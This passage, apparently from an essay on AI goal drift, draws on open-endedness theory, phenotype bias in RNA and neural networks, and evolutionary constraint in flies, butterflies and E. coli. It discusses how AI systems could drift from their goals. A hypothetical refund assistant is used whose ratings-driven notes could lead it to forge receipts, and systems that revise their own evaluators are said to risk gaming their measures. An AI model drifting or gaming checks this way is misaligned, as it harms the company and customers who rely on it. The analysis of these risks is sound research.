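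### Uses that nobody can list

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, with Giuseppe Longo, Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and others, denies that the space of possibilities already existed in a form anyone could have written down. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), Kauffman argues that a screwdriver has an indefinite number of uses, so no algorithm can list them all or, in general, find a new one. Similarly, when bacteria evolve in a new environment, some part of a cell may acquire a new use, and if that use helps the cell survive, it becomes relevant to the lineage's future evolution. Physicists predict motion by first fixing the space of possible states, but in evolution the relevant space keeps changing in ways that nobody can state beforehand. Kauffman infers that no law of motion can describe the evolution of life.

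In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), Longo, Maël Montévil and Kauffman add that new organisms create new niches, or ways of living, for others. A niche enables another species to evolve but does not cause it to, and selection does not act to create the niche.

Supporters of this view differ on how much it rules out. *Biocosmology* (2022) claims at least "a pragmatic impossibility" and notes that some people go further. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) makes one of the boldest claims. It points out that an engine block can serve as a paperweight, and that we can't list all its other uses. In set theory, two sets are equal if they have the same members. The paper concludes that set theory cannot handle uses, and therefore that nobody can deduce the future of life with any mathematics based on set theory, which includes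 nearly all mathematics. This doesn't follow, because mathematicians prove theorems about the set of all programs that run for ever, even though no algorithm can list them.

The screwdriver argument also has a gap. A very short program can list the whole numbers even though they never end, so Kauffman needs the further claim that no rule can list the uses of a screwdriver. Computational universality, the ability of one machine to run any program, gives a reason to doubt this claim. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has described a short program that runs every computable history in turn, a little at a time. If a world with screwdrivers is computable, then every use of a screwdriver in that world appears somewhere in the program's output.

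But the output is unlabelled, so someone still has to look at a stretch of it and recognise that a person is opening a tin of paint. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can do this sort of recognising for every program. Universality therefore answers the claim that nobody could list the possibilities, but not the more modest claim that nobody could list all their uses. The reply also assumes that the world is computable, and Longo, Montévil and Kauffman stress that some mutations come from random quantum events. Randomness prevents anyone from predicting which mutation will happen, but a program can still list every DNA sequence up to a given length.

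Taylor instead replies that what a structure does depends on its surroundings. A screwdriver can't open a tin of paint until tins of paint exist. A fixed structure can therefore have any number of uses under fixed laws, as long as its surroundings keep changing. This applies equally to I-beams, bacteria and database fields.

The dispute has limited importance for someone trying to constrain a machine. On either view, a list of forbidden behaviours will be incomplete, but designers can remove a tool without knowing all its uses. If the refund assistant has no access to the payment system, it can't misuse payments, even in ways its designers didn't foresee, unless it finds another route to the money.

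### Do fixed concepts and goals run out?

Several papers from 2026 argue that AI systems with fixed concepts or goals will eventually stop producing anything new. If that were true in general, it would also limit drift.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that today's systems search among combinations of concepts that people gave them. They describe a "vocabulary gap", the difficulty of inventing lasting new concepts, and a "verifier gap", the difficulty of judging a new concept whose value will only appear later. They count a concept as new only if, across a family of tasks, it shortens the solutions by more in total than the length of its own definition and makes some tasks solvable within a search budget that was previously too small. A fixed vocabulary in this sense therefore makes solutions slow to find, but not impossible.

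Cao and Yang rank systems on four levels and judge that none clearly reaches the top one, where a system invents its own concepts and standards. They offer no theorem or experiment, and such judgements are hard to make, as one of their own examples shows. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat's program AM seemed to be inventing mathematical concepts. Lenat later concluded that much of this came from the notation, in which random changes to a short program often produced meaningful mathematics, so in Taylor's terms the extra space was already there.

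Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, prove a limit on what a model can produce when it generates candidate discoveries, keeps those that pass a check, and retrains on what it kept. The model's support is the set of outputs it has a probability above zero of producing. If retraining never adds anything to the support, the model will never produce anything outside the support it started with.

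The proof is one line long. The result excludes very little for language models, because they give almost every text some probability. Avestimehr and colleagues say that the relevant limit for such models is "effective support", the outputs likely enough to appear within the available computing budget. Outputs outside this limit are improbable rather than impossible, and retraining can make them more or less likely.

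They also analyse how far. Suppose that in every round an accepted output scores higher than some undiscovered one by at least Δ, and that η is the strength of retraining. The undiscovered output's probability relative to the accepted one then shrinks by a factor of at least e<sup>ηΔ</sup> each round. With its chances shrinking this fast, the output may never appear. Engineers can prevent this by anchoring, which means pulling the model part of the way back towards a fixed base distribution B at each update. Then

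e<sup>−C</sup>B(x) ≤ Q<sub>t</sub>(x) ≤ e<sup>C</sup>B(x)

where C depends on how far the model started from the base and on how strong the retraining is compared with the anchoring.

Avestimehr and colleagues are interested in discovery, but x could also be a bad output, such as a forged receipt. With C = 2, an output with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution can never become more than about seven times as likely, or less than about a seventh as likely, however long retraining goes on. With enough tries, it will therefore almost certainly appear. Anchoring limits how common a bad behaviour becomes, but it also stops the behaviour from dying out. These results are for a simplified model that adjusts probabilities directly, and Avestimehr and colleagues don't claim that it captures everything that happens when a neural network trains.

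*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) proves a broader-sounding theorem about fixed architectures, meaning systems with a fixed starting state and a fixed, computable rule for changing it. Let H<sub>n</sub> be the system's history up to its n-th revision of itself, and let K(H<sub>n</sub>) be the length of the shortest program that prints that history. If the system is closed, its history can be reproduced from its starting description and the number n, so K(H<sub>n</sub>) is at most a constant plus 2 log<sub>2</sub> n. If every revision also added new information, increasing K(H<sub>n</sub>) by at least c > 0 bits, then K(H<sub>n</sub>) would be at least K(H<sub>0</sub>) + cn, which eventually exceeds that upper limit. A closed system with a fixed architecture therefore cannot keep adding at least c bits of new information with every revision.

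The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that something is new only if a fixed program could not have generated it. By this measure, a machine that printed every theorem of arithmetic in turn would produce almost no novelty, while tossing coins would produce plenty. Hegelich and colleagues accept that a short program can generate endless apparent complexity, and that a system can exceed the theorem's limit if it receives information from outside. They recommend an external memory that many agents share. The refund assistant gets information from customers and has notes, so the theorem doesn't limit it.

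Hegelich and colleagues also argue that learning towards a fixed purpose levels off. If more experience never lowers performance and performance has a ceiling, it must settle at some value. Choosing new purposes from a fixed stock only postpones the levelling off. They describe a purpose by the set of signals it makes relevant, and require each new purpose to use at least one signal that no earlier purpose used. A system that can distinguish 300 signals could therefore adopt at most 300 purposes. However, a drifting system need not follow that rule and could reuse old signals in new combinations, of which there are 2<sup>300</sup> for 300 signals.

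An agent's behaviour may keep changing after its performance levels off. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) study bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. They ask how much information about its environment an agent needs to reach a given average reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep improving in a way that makes this amount grow at a steady rate. With 1,000 possible actions, the amount can't keep growing, because about ten bits are enough to identify the best action.

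Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example is like an endless row of switches. Each switch adds to the reward or, more often, subtracts from it, and the agent chooses a finite number to turn on. There are always more good switches to find. They prove that a suitable agent keeps learning useful things indefinitely, while an agent that only considers a fixed number of switches levels off. In a variant, each try either succeeds or fails, so the success rate can't exceed 100%. The environment is still open-ended, because each step closer to 100% takes more knowledge. The agent's goal stays the same and its success rate approaches a ceiling, but its behaviour keeps changing. No real environment has infinitely many switches, though one with a great many could be effectively open-ended.

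### Systems that revise their own standards

Cao and Yang want AI systems to develop new standards for judging their own ideas, because a fixed test can't score things it wasn't designed for. But they warn that a system able to revise its own evaluators "may also drift from its original objectives", learn to game the measures it uses, or create harmful concepts. They think the same things that make such a system open-ended make it hard to constrain. They call for human oversight, outside checks and limits on self-modification from the start, and consider the design of these constraints an open problem as critical as capability.

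An early precedent is Lenat's next program, Eurisko, which could revise its own rules of thumb, including those for deciding what was worth pursuing. Some rules ended up being credited with successes they had not contributed to. Cao and Yang's remedy is to check a system's stand-in measures against real outcomes whenever those arrive, and to go by the outcomes when the two disagree. This works only if someone outside the system decides what counts as a real outcome.

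Hegelich and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that an open-ended system must be able to revise its own purposes, although it need not replace them all the time. They describe a population whose values converge as "a structural failure mode rather than a desirable alignment equilibrium". A company that wants its assistant to keep the goals it was given would call much of this revision goal drift. But their theorem requires a change in at least one of four things, one of which is new information from outside, so it doesn't show that goals have to change. Zhu and Van Roy's agent always has more to learn, even though its goal stays the same.

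## Which outcomes a fixed map from genes to traits makes likely

A system can have a vast range of possible behaviours but show only a few of them. For several simple biological systems, researchers have counted how many genotypes lead to each phenotype, and some phenotypes have billions of times as many genotypes as others. When genetic changes arise at random, these counts largely predict which new phenotypes appear and how soon.

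### Counting sequences and shapes

RNA is the best-studied case because a computer can quickly predict how a short chain folds. The phenotype is the chain's shape, meaning the pattern of bonds between its units. Each unit is one of four kinds, so there are 4<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences of 20 units. Schaper and Louis, in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, computed the shape of every one. The most common of the roughly 11,200 shapes has about ten billion times as many sequences as the rarest. If the shapes had equal shares, each would have about 100 million sequences.

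The frequency of a phenotype p is F<sub>p</sub> = N<sub>p</sub>/N<sub>G</sub>, where N<sub>p</sub> is the number of genotypes that produce it and N<sub>G</sub> is the total number of genotypes. Large differences in frequency between phenotypes are called phenotype bias. Longer RNA chains have too many possible sequences to fold them all, so researchers sample sequences at random and count the shapes they get. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2021) estimates that in chains of 100 units, the most common shape is more than 10<sup>50</sup> times as frequent as the rarest.

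### How long a trait takes to appear

Suppose a population has N members, each with a genome of L letters, and each letter has a small chance μ of changing in every generation. Almost every mutant then has just one mutation, and the population produces about NLμ mutants per generation. If a fraction φ of these mutants have phenotype p, the expected number with p in each generation is

m = NLμφ

The chance that none appears in one generation is about e<sup>−m</sup>, so the chance that none appears in T generations is e<sup>−mT</sup>. Setting this to one half gives the median time to discovery:

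T = ln 2 / (NLμφ)

If a mutation were the same as drawing a new genotype at random, φ would equal F<sub>p</sub>, and a trait half as frequent would take twice as long to appear. Schaper and Louis found that this is true of RNA as a first approximation.

For example, if a population produces a million mutants per generation, a trait with a frequency of one in a thousand appears about a thousand times every generation, while one with a frequency of one in a billion appears about once every thousand generations. A thousand generations take about six weeks for bacteria that divide every hour and about 25,000 years for people.

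The formula assumes that the population is varied enough to explore the surroundings of every genotype that shares its current phenotype. A population of near-identical members mostly keeps producing the same mutants, so adding members hardly speeds up discovery. In simulations with 100 chains of 20 units, discovery took about 14 times as long as the formula predicts, but rarer shapes still took proportionally longer to find.

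Those simulations started from the third most common shape. The new shapes that were easiest to reach appeared within about a thousand generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could produce had not appeared, and Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take over 10<sup>13</sup> generations. Another 2,580 shapes were more than one mutation away from every sequence in the starting group. Four of the most common of these shapes did appear, at about the time expected for double mutations.

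### How the fitter trait can lose

Selection can't favour a trait that hasn't appeared. In a population with a million mutants per generation, a slightly useful trait that occurs in one in a thousand mutants is present from the start. A far more useful trait that occurs in one in a billion takes about a thousand generations to appear, and by then the first may have taken over. If no single mutation leads from the first trait to the second, the population may keep the first.

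Schaper and Louis simulated this with a population of 1,000 RNA chains, each 12 units long. Two new shapes were fitter than the existing one, but mutations produced one of them about 45 times as often as the other. The more frequent shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rarer one was far fitter.

*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) reports the same effect in biomorphs, the branching figures from Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker*. Two figures were fitter than the original. The fitter of the two was about 50 times less likely to arise than the other, and it seldom replaced the original first at any of the fitness advantages tested, because being fitter did not make it appear sooner. Selection still mattered, since it ensured that one of the two replaced the original. These results cover only the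 first replacement. A population could later reach the fitter figure by going back through the original, though strong selection makes this unlikely.

Dawkins had used biomorphs to make nearly the opposite point, that selection can find very rare things. He also imagined a monkey typing a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. With 27 keys, the chance of typing it in one attempt is about one in 10<sup>40</sup>. But if something keeps each correct letter as it appears, the monkey needs about 27 tries per letter, or about 750 keystrokes in all.

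The discovery formula describes only a single step from the current phenotype, so an outcome with a tiny frequency can still arrive quickly if selection rewards every step towards it. This could happen with the refund assistant, because each slightly more generous refund may earn a slightly better rating. Counting the sets of notes that lead to extreme generosity could then badly underestimate the risk.

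### Phenotypes that no genotype produces

Some phenotypes have a frequency of zero. Borenstein and Krakauer (2008) studied this in *An End to Endless Forms* with a simple model of development. A genotype is a list of r genetic switches, each on or off, and a phenotype is a list of k traits, each present or absent. A table D with one row per trait records whether each switch promotes the trait (+1) or suppresses it (−1). A trait appears if the entries in its row for the switches that are on add up to more than zero. This gives p = H(Dg), where p is the phenotype, g is the genotype, and H turns positive numbers into 1 and the rest into 0.

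Borenstein and Krakauer filled in the table D at random, kept it fixed, and worked out the phenotype for every possible genotype, then did the same with many other random tables. With 18 switches and 18 traits, there are 262,144 conceivable phenotypes, but on average only about 5% of them appeared. The rest are impossible as long as D stays the same. For example, two traits with identical rows in the table always appear together, so no genotype can produce one without the other. If the rows are only similar, it is harder to get one trait without the other.

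The first few switches each roughly doubled the number of phenotypes, but the effect shrank with each addition, and the eighteenth multiplied the number by less than 1.4. The resulting phenotypes were also alike, with those of two random genotypes differing on average in only 4.6 of the 14 traits, compared with seven for two phenotypes chosen at random from all the conceivable ones.

This is the strongest sort of limit a fixed map can impose, but it depends entirely on the table staying fixed. A different table hides different phenotypes, so evolution could reach a hidden phenotype by changing how the switches act on the traits. The tables were random rather than measured in any organism, so the 5% is not an estimate for real animals. Nobody knows what share of conceivable behaviours a frozen language model makes unreachable in this way.

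### The shapes found in nature

Dingle and colleagues tested how far phenotype bias predicts what evolution has produced. They took natural RNA molecules that function in the cell directly, rather than encoding a protein, and compared their shapes with those of random sequences. They grouped similar shapes together because changing a single bond often doesn't affect a molecule's function. They used finer groups for the two shortest sequence lengths.

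| Length (units) | Possible shapes (approximate) | Shapes found in nature | Random sequences drawn | Natural shapes among the random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10<sup>4</sup> | 18 | 5 million | 18 |
| 55 | 10<sup>7</sup> | 63 | 5 million | 63 |
| 70 | 10<sup>6</sup> | 16 | 1 million | 16 |
| 85 | 10<sup>8</sup> | 25 | 1 million | 24 |
| 100 | 10<sup>9</sup> | 35 | 1 million | 35 |
| 126 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 68 | 1 million | 68 |

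The random sequences produced 224 of the 225 natural shapes. At length 126, a million random sequences produced every natural shape, even though they were fewer than one in 10<sup>69</sup> of the possible sequences. Shapes that were common among random sequences also tended to be common in nature, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.95 on a logarithmic scale.

Dingle and colleagues conclude that phenotype bias, not natural selection, is the main reason these shapes occur in nature. They suggest that once a good enough shape has evolved, selection mostly refines the sequence without changing the shape. Selection is still needed to explain why the molecules work, because a random sequence with the right shape probably wouldn't.

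The researchers used the same software to fold the natural and the random sequences, so an error in it could make the two look more alike than they are. But they got similar results from a second database, whose shapes come from comparing related sequences. Biologists have also studied some molecules more than others, and the shape of transfer RNA, which helps to build proteins, is overrepresented in the data. Common shapes also tend to survive mutation better, which may itself be an advantage, so selection could explain part of the match. Whole organisms are harder to study this way because researchers cannot list all the possible genotypes, though they have measured bias in insects and other animals.

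### Why simple forms are more frequent

A biomorph's genotype is nine whole numbers. Martin and colleagues let the first eight take seven values each and the ninth take eight, which gives 46,118,408 genotypes. They drew every figure on a 30-by-30 pixel grid and counted two figures as the same if they filled the same pixels. This left about 9.8 million distinct figures. About 9 million came from only two genotypes each, while a few very simple ones came from hundreds of thousands.

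Much of this is due to the ninth gene, which sets how many times the figure branches. A figure that branches only once or twice doesn't use most of the other genes. Each unused gene can take any of its seven values without changing the figure, which multiplies the number of genotypes that produce it by seven. Simple figures were still more frequent with the ninth gene held fixed, partly because many different sets of overlapping lines look like one vertical line.

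Martin and colleagues relate this to a more general idea, in which the monkey types computer programs instead of text. A string of 1,000 characters that repeats "01" is hopelessly unlikely if the monkey has to type every character. But a program of 21 characters can print it, and the monkey is far more likely to hit on that. An earlier mathematical result expresses the idea as a limit on the probability P(x) that a random input produces the output x:

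P(x) ≤ 2<sup>−aK̃(x)+b</sup>

Here K̃(x) estimates the complexity of x, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so researchers estimate it from how short a compression method can make a description of x. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper limit on an output's probability, so 20 extra bits lower that limit by a factor of about a million.

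The formula sets only an upper limit, and some simple outputs are rare too. It also does not imply that evolution will always produce simple things. Complex forms far outnumber simple ones, so a mutation may be more likely to produce a complex form than a simple one, even though each particular complex form is improbable.

The bias towards simplicity also fails in some maps. Random tables like the one Borenstein and Krakauer used strongly favour some phenotypes, but Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, report that the favoured ones are not especially simple. These tables contain a great deal of random information, which is reflected in the phenotypes they favour. A map with an elaborate history could similarly favour elaborate outcomes. That might well apply to a trained language model, whose billions of weights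 store a great deal of information about its training text.

Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues were mainly interested in what a mutation does to a phenotype that already exists. The chance that x turns into y has a similar limit:

P(x→y) ≤ 2<sup>−aK̃(y|x)−b</sup>

The conditional complexity K̃(y|x) is the extra information needed to make y from x. For example, "abbabbabb" takes little extra information to make from "abb". A mutation is therefore most likely to lead to something simple or similar to what was there before. Tests of this used models of a biological clock, gene regulation, seal teeth and two aspects of protein structure. In the first three models, transitions became less likely as conditional complexity rose for about nine in ten starting forms, but this held for fewer than half in the two protein models. It was harder to predict how steeply the probability fell.

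All these maps give each genotype one phenotype, but a real RNA chain can flip between several shapes. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* (Martin, 2026) allows for this and finds that phenotype bias remains but weakens as the outcomes become more random. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a similar weakening is possible in them.

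### What random neural networks compute

In a neural network, the weights correspond to the genotype, and the function the network computes corresponds to the phenotype. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can form 128 patterns, and each function gives a yes-or-no answer for every pattern, so there are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible functions. The network could express almost all of them.

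Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and recorded which function each one computed. Some functions came up many times, and all the common ones were simple. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The frequencies fitted a rule in which the r-th most common function has a probability of 1/(r ln 2<sup>128</sup>). This gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and makes the rarest about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Most of that range is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws can't measure probabilities much below one in ten billion.

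A bias towards simple functions could explain why neural networks generalise. A large network can fit its training examples in countless ways, many of which fail on new cases. If most of the weight settings that fit the examples compute simple functions, and if real patterns are mostly simple, a network that fits the examples will probably do well on new cases too. But this assumes that training is about equally likely to reach any of the settings that fit, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did. Many researchers think that gradient descent itself steers networks towards settings that generalise.

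*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tested the assumption by training 10,000 to a million networks at a time, each with different starting weights, and recording which functions they learned. Dingle and colleagues, who compare these results with their own on RNA, report that random sampling predicted quite well how often training found each function.

Another test replaces gradient descent with "guess and check", in which a computer draws random weights until a network happens to fit the training examples. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews the conflicting results. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues found that guessing worked about as well as gradient descent. In 2024, Peleg and Hein found that it did worse, and blamed the earlier result on how Chiang and colleagues had set up the networks. But they could use at most 32 training examples, because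 guessing takes far too long with more. Yang and colleagues used a method from physics to study larger training sets, and their results mostly favoured random sampling.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and trained them on 30, 300 or 600 images. To estimate how many weight settings fit all the training images, and how well those settings did on new ones, they ran a random walk through the possible settings, steering it away from levels of accuracy it had already visited often. Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also stresses the amount of data, and argues that the solutions that generalise well need not be the ones with the most weight settings.

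The network's width and depth matter too. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied simplified networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. They proved that guess and check gets worse as these networks get wider, until it does no better than ignoring the data. As the networks get deeper, it improves until it is perfect, at least in the simplest version. Gradient descent did well in both cases. So architecture alone explains what some networks learn, while others need gradient descent.

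The dispute matters for deciding which layer to hold fixed to limit drift. If architecture mostly determines which functions a network learns, changing the learning rule will make little difference. The training data matter either way, since they determine which functions fit. When two functions fit the data equally well, a bias towards simplicity may decide which one the network learns. This may be why the CoinRun agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin, although nobody has counted the weight settings that produce each behaviour.

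### What such counts can say about values

Nobody has counted how many weight settings give a network honest or dishonest values. The closest work on a language model is *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which estimates the chance that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. But its method compares networks by their outputs, so it would count two networks with the same values but different writing styles as different.

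To count values, one would first have to decide when two networks have the same values. Even for RNA, the counts depend on how finely one distinguishes shapes. For chains of 55 units, Dingle and colleagues needed about ten thousand random sequences to find all the natural shapes with the coarsest grouping and about ten million with the finest. Values pose a further difficulty because the same behaviour is compatible with many different goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows.

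The simplicity bound is hard to apply to goals for a similar reason. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues restrict it to distinct shapes and patterns, and exclude traits such as height and eye colour because compression gives no meaningful measure of their complexity. One could write a goal down and compress the text, but the compressed length would depend on which concepts the system already has. For example, a system without a concept of fairness would need a long rulebook in place of the short instruction "Treat customers fairly".

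The RNA results show that counting possible goals is the wrong way to estimate how likely each one is. This weakens the argument, made by some people, that AI is likely to go wrong because misaligned configurations outnumber aligned ones. RNA chains of 126 units have about a trillion possible shapes, but Martin and colleagues note that the 68 found in nature are all among the 96 most frequent. If values were similar, a huge number of bad goals might hardly ever arise, but one simple bad goal could also be more likely than all the good ones together.

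Counting a specific behaviour is more practical. The company could generate a million sets of notes like those its assistant writes, and check how many lead the assistant to forge a receipt. If none did, the chance per set would probably be below three in a million, because at that rate a million sets would produce at least one forgery about 95% of the time. But this estimate applies only to notes generated in the same way. In real use, customers' ratings influence which notes build up, and if those ratings reward each small step towards forgery, the assistant could end up with notes that a random sample would almost never include.

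## Limits and breakthroughs in the evolution of living organisms

In living organisms, researchers can measure the changes in form that mutation tends to produce, then check whether species have evolved in the same directions. If they have, inherited machinery may have steered evolution. Determining whether it also limited evolution requires different evidence.

### Fly wings

For *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution* (2017), Houle, Bolstad and colleagues measured the size of more than 50,000 wings and the positions of 12 points where veins meet on each. They used inbred fruit flies to estimate how much variation new mutations add in each generation, and compared this with the differences among 112 related species that had diverged over at least 40 million years. Mutation moved the veins much more in some directions than in others, and the species had diverged most in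 the same directions. A direction with twice as much variation from mutation had about twice as much divergence.

Rohner and Berger (2023), in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, measured random differences in shape between flies' left and right wings. Because a fly's two wings share the same genes and surroundings, these differences arise as the wings grow. In 87 males of one species of scavenger fly, the differences followed much the same directions as the divergence among 36 related species and subspecies. In *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* (2025), Rohner and Berger used published drawings and photographs to extend the comparison to more than 900 species and 185 million years.

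| Study | Variation measured within one species | Divergence compared | Share of differences in divergence accounted for (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houle and colleagues | New mutations | Fruit fly species | 92% |
| Rohner and Berger, 2023 | Left-right differences | Scavenger flies | 77% |
| Rohner and Berger, 2023 | Left-right differences | Fruit fly species | 38% |
| Rohner and Berger, 2025 | New mutations | 43 families of flies | 79% |
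| Rohner and Berger, 2025 | Left-right differences | 43 families of flies | 76% |

Fly wings have evolved far too slowly for the supply of variation from mutation to have set the pace. Houle and colleagues calculated that 187 generations of mutation produce as much variation as an average million years of wing evolution, which is about ten million fly generations. If chance alone had decided which mutations spread (called genetic drift, which is unrelated to goal drift), the wings would have diverged more than 10,000 times as fast. Artificial selection can change wing shape more within tens of generations than it usually changes in a million years. Every aspect of the wing that the researchers measured had evolved to some extent, so they found none that was unable to evolve.

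The supply of mutations could still be the limit if nearly all of them harm the fly in some other way. But the harm would have to be about the same for every direction of change in wing shape, which Houle and colleagues consider implausible. Rohner and Berger looked for such harm in 71 genetic lines of scavenger fly. They found no link between wing shape and lifespan, survival, speed of development, body size or early reproduction, though their experiment could have missed small effects.

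They think it more likely that selection shaped both the variation and the divergence. Suppose a fly's wing works badly if a certain vein shifts sideways but works well enough if it shifts lengthways. Selection would keep species from diverging sideways. Over a long time, it might also favour flies whose development resists sideways shifts, so that mutations would mostly move the vein lengthways. Variation would then predict divergence without limiting it. Theorists disagree about how often selection can reshape development like this.

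Cai (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*. Many mutations change both the size and the shape of a wing, so selection on size also removes mutations that change shape. Cai simulated populations with the measured pattern of mutation and selected only on size. Shape still diverged in the directions that mutation favoured, and strong selection slowed this divergence about a hundredfold, well short of the ten-thousandfold gap in real wings.

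If selection explains the match, wing shape could evolve in a new direction fairly quickly when selection starts to favour something different. The 2023 study has some evidence of this, because populations of one scavenger fly differ with latitude mainly in relative wing width, which left-right differences predict poorly. Similarly, a refund assistant might usually drift in the ways its answers already vary, but this wouldn't rule out drift in other ways.

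### Traits that lag behind

Variation also predicts long-term change in many other traits. Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024), in *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, compared variation with change in hundreds of traits of living species and in 589 fossil series. They measured a trait's evolvability as its heritable variation relative to its average value. Evolvability accounted for 30% of the differences in how far traits had diverged among populations, 12% among species and 37% in the fossil series. Traits with twice the evolvability had diverged about 38% more among populations.

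Again, the supply of variation seems too large to have limited evolution by itself. The fossils typically differed by 5% from the average of their series. Moderate selection on a moderately variable trait could produce that change in 29 generations, and the median gap between one fossil sample and the next was 35,115 years. Holstad and colleagues also reject, as a general explanation, the idea that selection shaped both variation and divergence. It would require the strength of selection against departures from the ideal form to differ at least ten-thousandfold between traits.

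They suggest instead that conditions change back and forth too quickly for populations to keep up. Suppose the best value of a trait wanders around a central value with variance V, and tends to return to the centre at rate a. The population follows it at rate r, which is proportional to the trait's evolvability. The variance of the population's average is then

D = Vr/(r + a)

If r equals a, D is half of V. If r is a tenth of a, D is only about 9% of V, because conditions reverse before the trait has moved far. Low evolvability therefore restricts a trait only while conditions keep reversing. If the best value shifted and stayed there, even a slowly evolving trait would eventually reach it.

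Holstad and colleagues accept that this can't explain the fly wings, whose differences have accumulated over many millions of years. *The Paradox of Predictability Provides a Bridge Between Micro- and Macroevolution* (Tsuboi, Sztepanacz and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which 30 of 36 studies found that variation predicted the pattern of divergence. The paper concludes that the correlation is real but that nobody can yet explain it over the longest periods.

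### Butterfly eyespots

Artificial selection is a more direct test of a limit, because a breeder can try to produce forms that a population does not normally have. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen, Beldade and colleagues, 2008) describes such an experiment on the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*. Its wings have several eyespots, each with a white centre, a black ring and a gold ring. Eyespots on the same butterfly tend to be similar in size and in how much gold they have. The genetic correlation between two eyespots was 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour, so one might expect both traits to respond similarly to selection.

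The researchers selected butterflies for ten generations. They succeeded in changing both eyespots in the same direction, in size and in colour. When they selected for changes in opposite directions, they soon had butterflies with one large eyespot and one small one, in combinations that the starting population did not contain. But they got no new combinations of a black eyespot with a gold one.

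Allen and colleagues think the difference comes from how eyespots develop. The centre of each eyespot releases its own signal, and a stronger signal makes a larger eyespot. The surrounding cells turn black where the signal is strong and gold where it is weaker. The strength needed for each colour seems to be the same across a large part of the wing, so a mutation that changes it changes several eyespots at once. The researchers could not rule out other causes, such as their starting population lacking the right rare mutations.

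Most related butterflies have the same restriction. *A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots* (Brattström, Aduse-Poku and colleagues, 2020) measured two forewing eyespots in 1,249 males from 288 species and subspecies. The colours of the two eyespots matched closely in every genus except *Heteropsis*, from Madagascar. In most *Heteropsis* species, the rear eyespot has a much wider yellow ring than the front one.

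To find out how this genus had escaped, the researchers moved signalling cells from the rear eyespot to places further forward on the wings of 473 pupae. The transplanted cells produced a narrow yellow ring near the front of the wing, but the ring became broad where their signal crossed a particular vein towards the rear. The signal was the same in both places, so the tissue behind that vein must have evolved a different response. After that change, eyespot colours in *Heteropsis* evolved much faster.

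The colour combination that ten generations of selection did not produce was therefore possible, but it required a change in the rules of development.

### Bacteria that keep improving

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began the longest-running test of whether improvement stops, using twelve populations of *E. coli*. Each day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and then run out of food. The laboratory freezes samples at regular intervals and can revive them later, so researchers can make a population compete against its own ancestor.

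Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, used such contests to track fitness over 50,000 generations. They compared two curves, in which w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

w = 1 + at/(t + b)

w = (bt + 1)<sup>a</sup>

The upper formula levels off at 1 + a. The lower one, a power law, rises more and more slowly but has no ceiling. With a at about 0.095 and b at about 0.005, the power law gives a fitness of about 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.55 after 20,000 and 1.7 after 50,000. It fitted the data better than the upper formula. When the researchers fitted both formulas to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the remaining 30,000 well, while the upper formula predicted too little improvement.

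"Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations" attributes the slowdown to diminishing returns, meaning that a helpful mutation helps less when the bacterium is already fit. Returns can diminish for ever without reaching zero. The power law can't hold for ever, because no bacterium can divide instantly, but that limit may be very distant. The formula gives a fitness of only about 4.7 times the ancestor's after 2.5 billion generations, which would take about a million years in Lenski's flasks.

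Most of this improvement is faster growth on the same food, a new means to the same end. But after about 31,000 generations, one population began to eat citrate, which had always been in the liquid but which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present. The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but it was switched on only in the absence of oxygen. A copying error duplicated the gene and put the new copy beside a stretch of DNA that is active in oxygen.

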